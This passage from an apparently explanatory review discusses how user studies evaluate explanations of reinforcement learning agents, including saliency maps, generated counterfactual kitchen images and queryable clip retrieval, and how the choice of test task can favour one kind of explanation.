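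| Identifying the overall goal | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Predicting the next sub-goal | Nobody has an agreed way to establish what the true sub-goal is |
| Saying what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken to answer | Times vary for many other reasons |

For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how well the team does its task, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. A team can succeed without any explanation, so researchers also need a comparison group that works without one.

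Time is best used to supplement these measures. In the goal experiment, participants who spent longer on the questions were only slightly more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.325).

### Matching the test to the explanation

An objective test can still favour one kind of explanation. SARFA, which was designed to explain single actions, came last when people had to identify an agent's goal, but Puri and colleagues concluded from studies of chess players that its saliency maps are easier to interpret than earlier ones. According to Gyevnar and Towers, the players had to solve puzzles with the help of an explanation. Knowing which pieces matter to a strong move helps people find that move, but it helps much less with working out an agent's goal over a whole game.

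Saliency maps also worked well in the test by Greydanus and colleagues, because they showed directly which agent relied on the hint pixels. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that saliency maps are useful when an agent is looking at the wrong thing.

The same caution applies to newer methods with much larger effects. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. For each snapshot, one group also saw a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed to act correctly. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations.

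| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the pictures took no longer and reported less effort and more trust. However, they could find many of the changes by comparing two pictures, so the explanation suited the task very closely. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained agents that failed when anything in the kitchen changed. Researchers could use the same test for saliency maps, reward decompositions and programs, although the method tested here is none of these.

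People may also understand an agent better when they can choose what to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds clips of an agent matching a user's description. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road and a river, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. A user can ask for clips in which it does this although the road ahead is clear. Participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed policy summary. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and looked for clips that would confirm or refute them.

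No study appears to compare saliency maps, reward bars and policy programs with the same agent, people and tasks. A fair comparison would be hard to design because the choice of task can favour one kind of explanation. Asking people to predict the next action would favour programs, since anyone who can follow the code can work out the answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that decision trees have a similar advantage when people are asked what would change an action. Questions about the agent's priorities favour reward bars, and questions about irrelevant parts of the input favour saliency maps.

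Results from separate experiments can't fill this gap because the experiments tested people differently. When Tambwekar and Gombolay tested programs and decision trees, participants could see the description of the policy while predicting the car's actions. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to predict each action before seeing its explanation. The better predictions with decision trees may therefore come from the easier test as much as from the kind of explanation.
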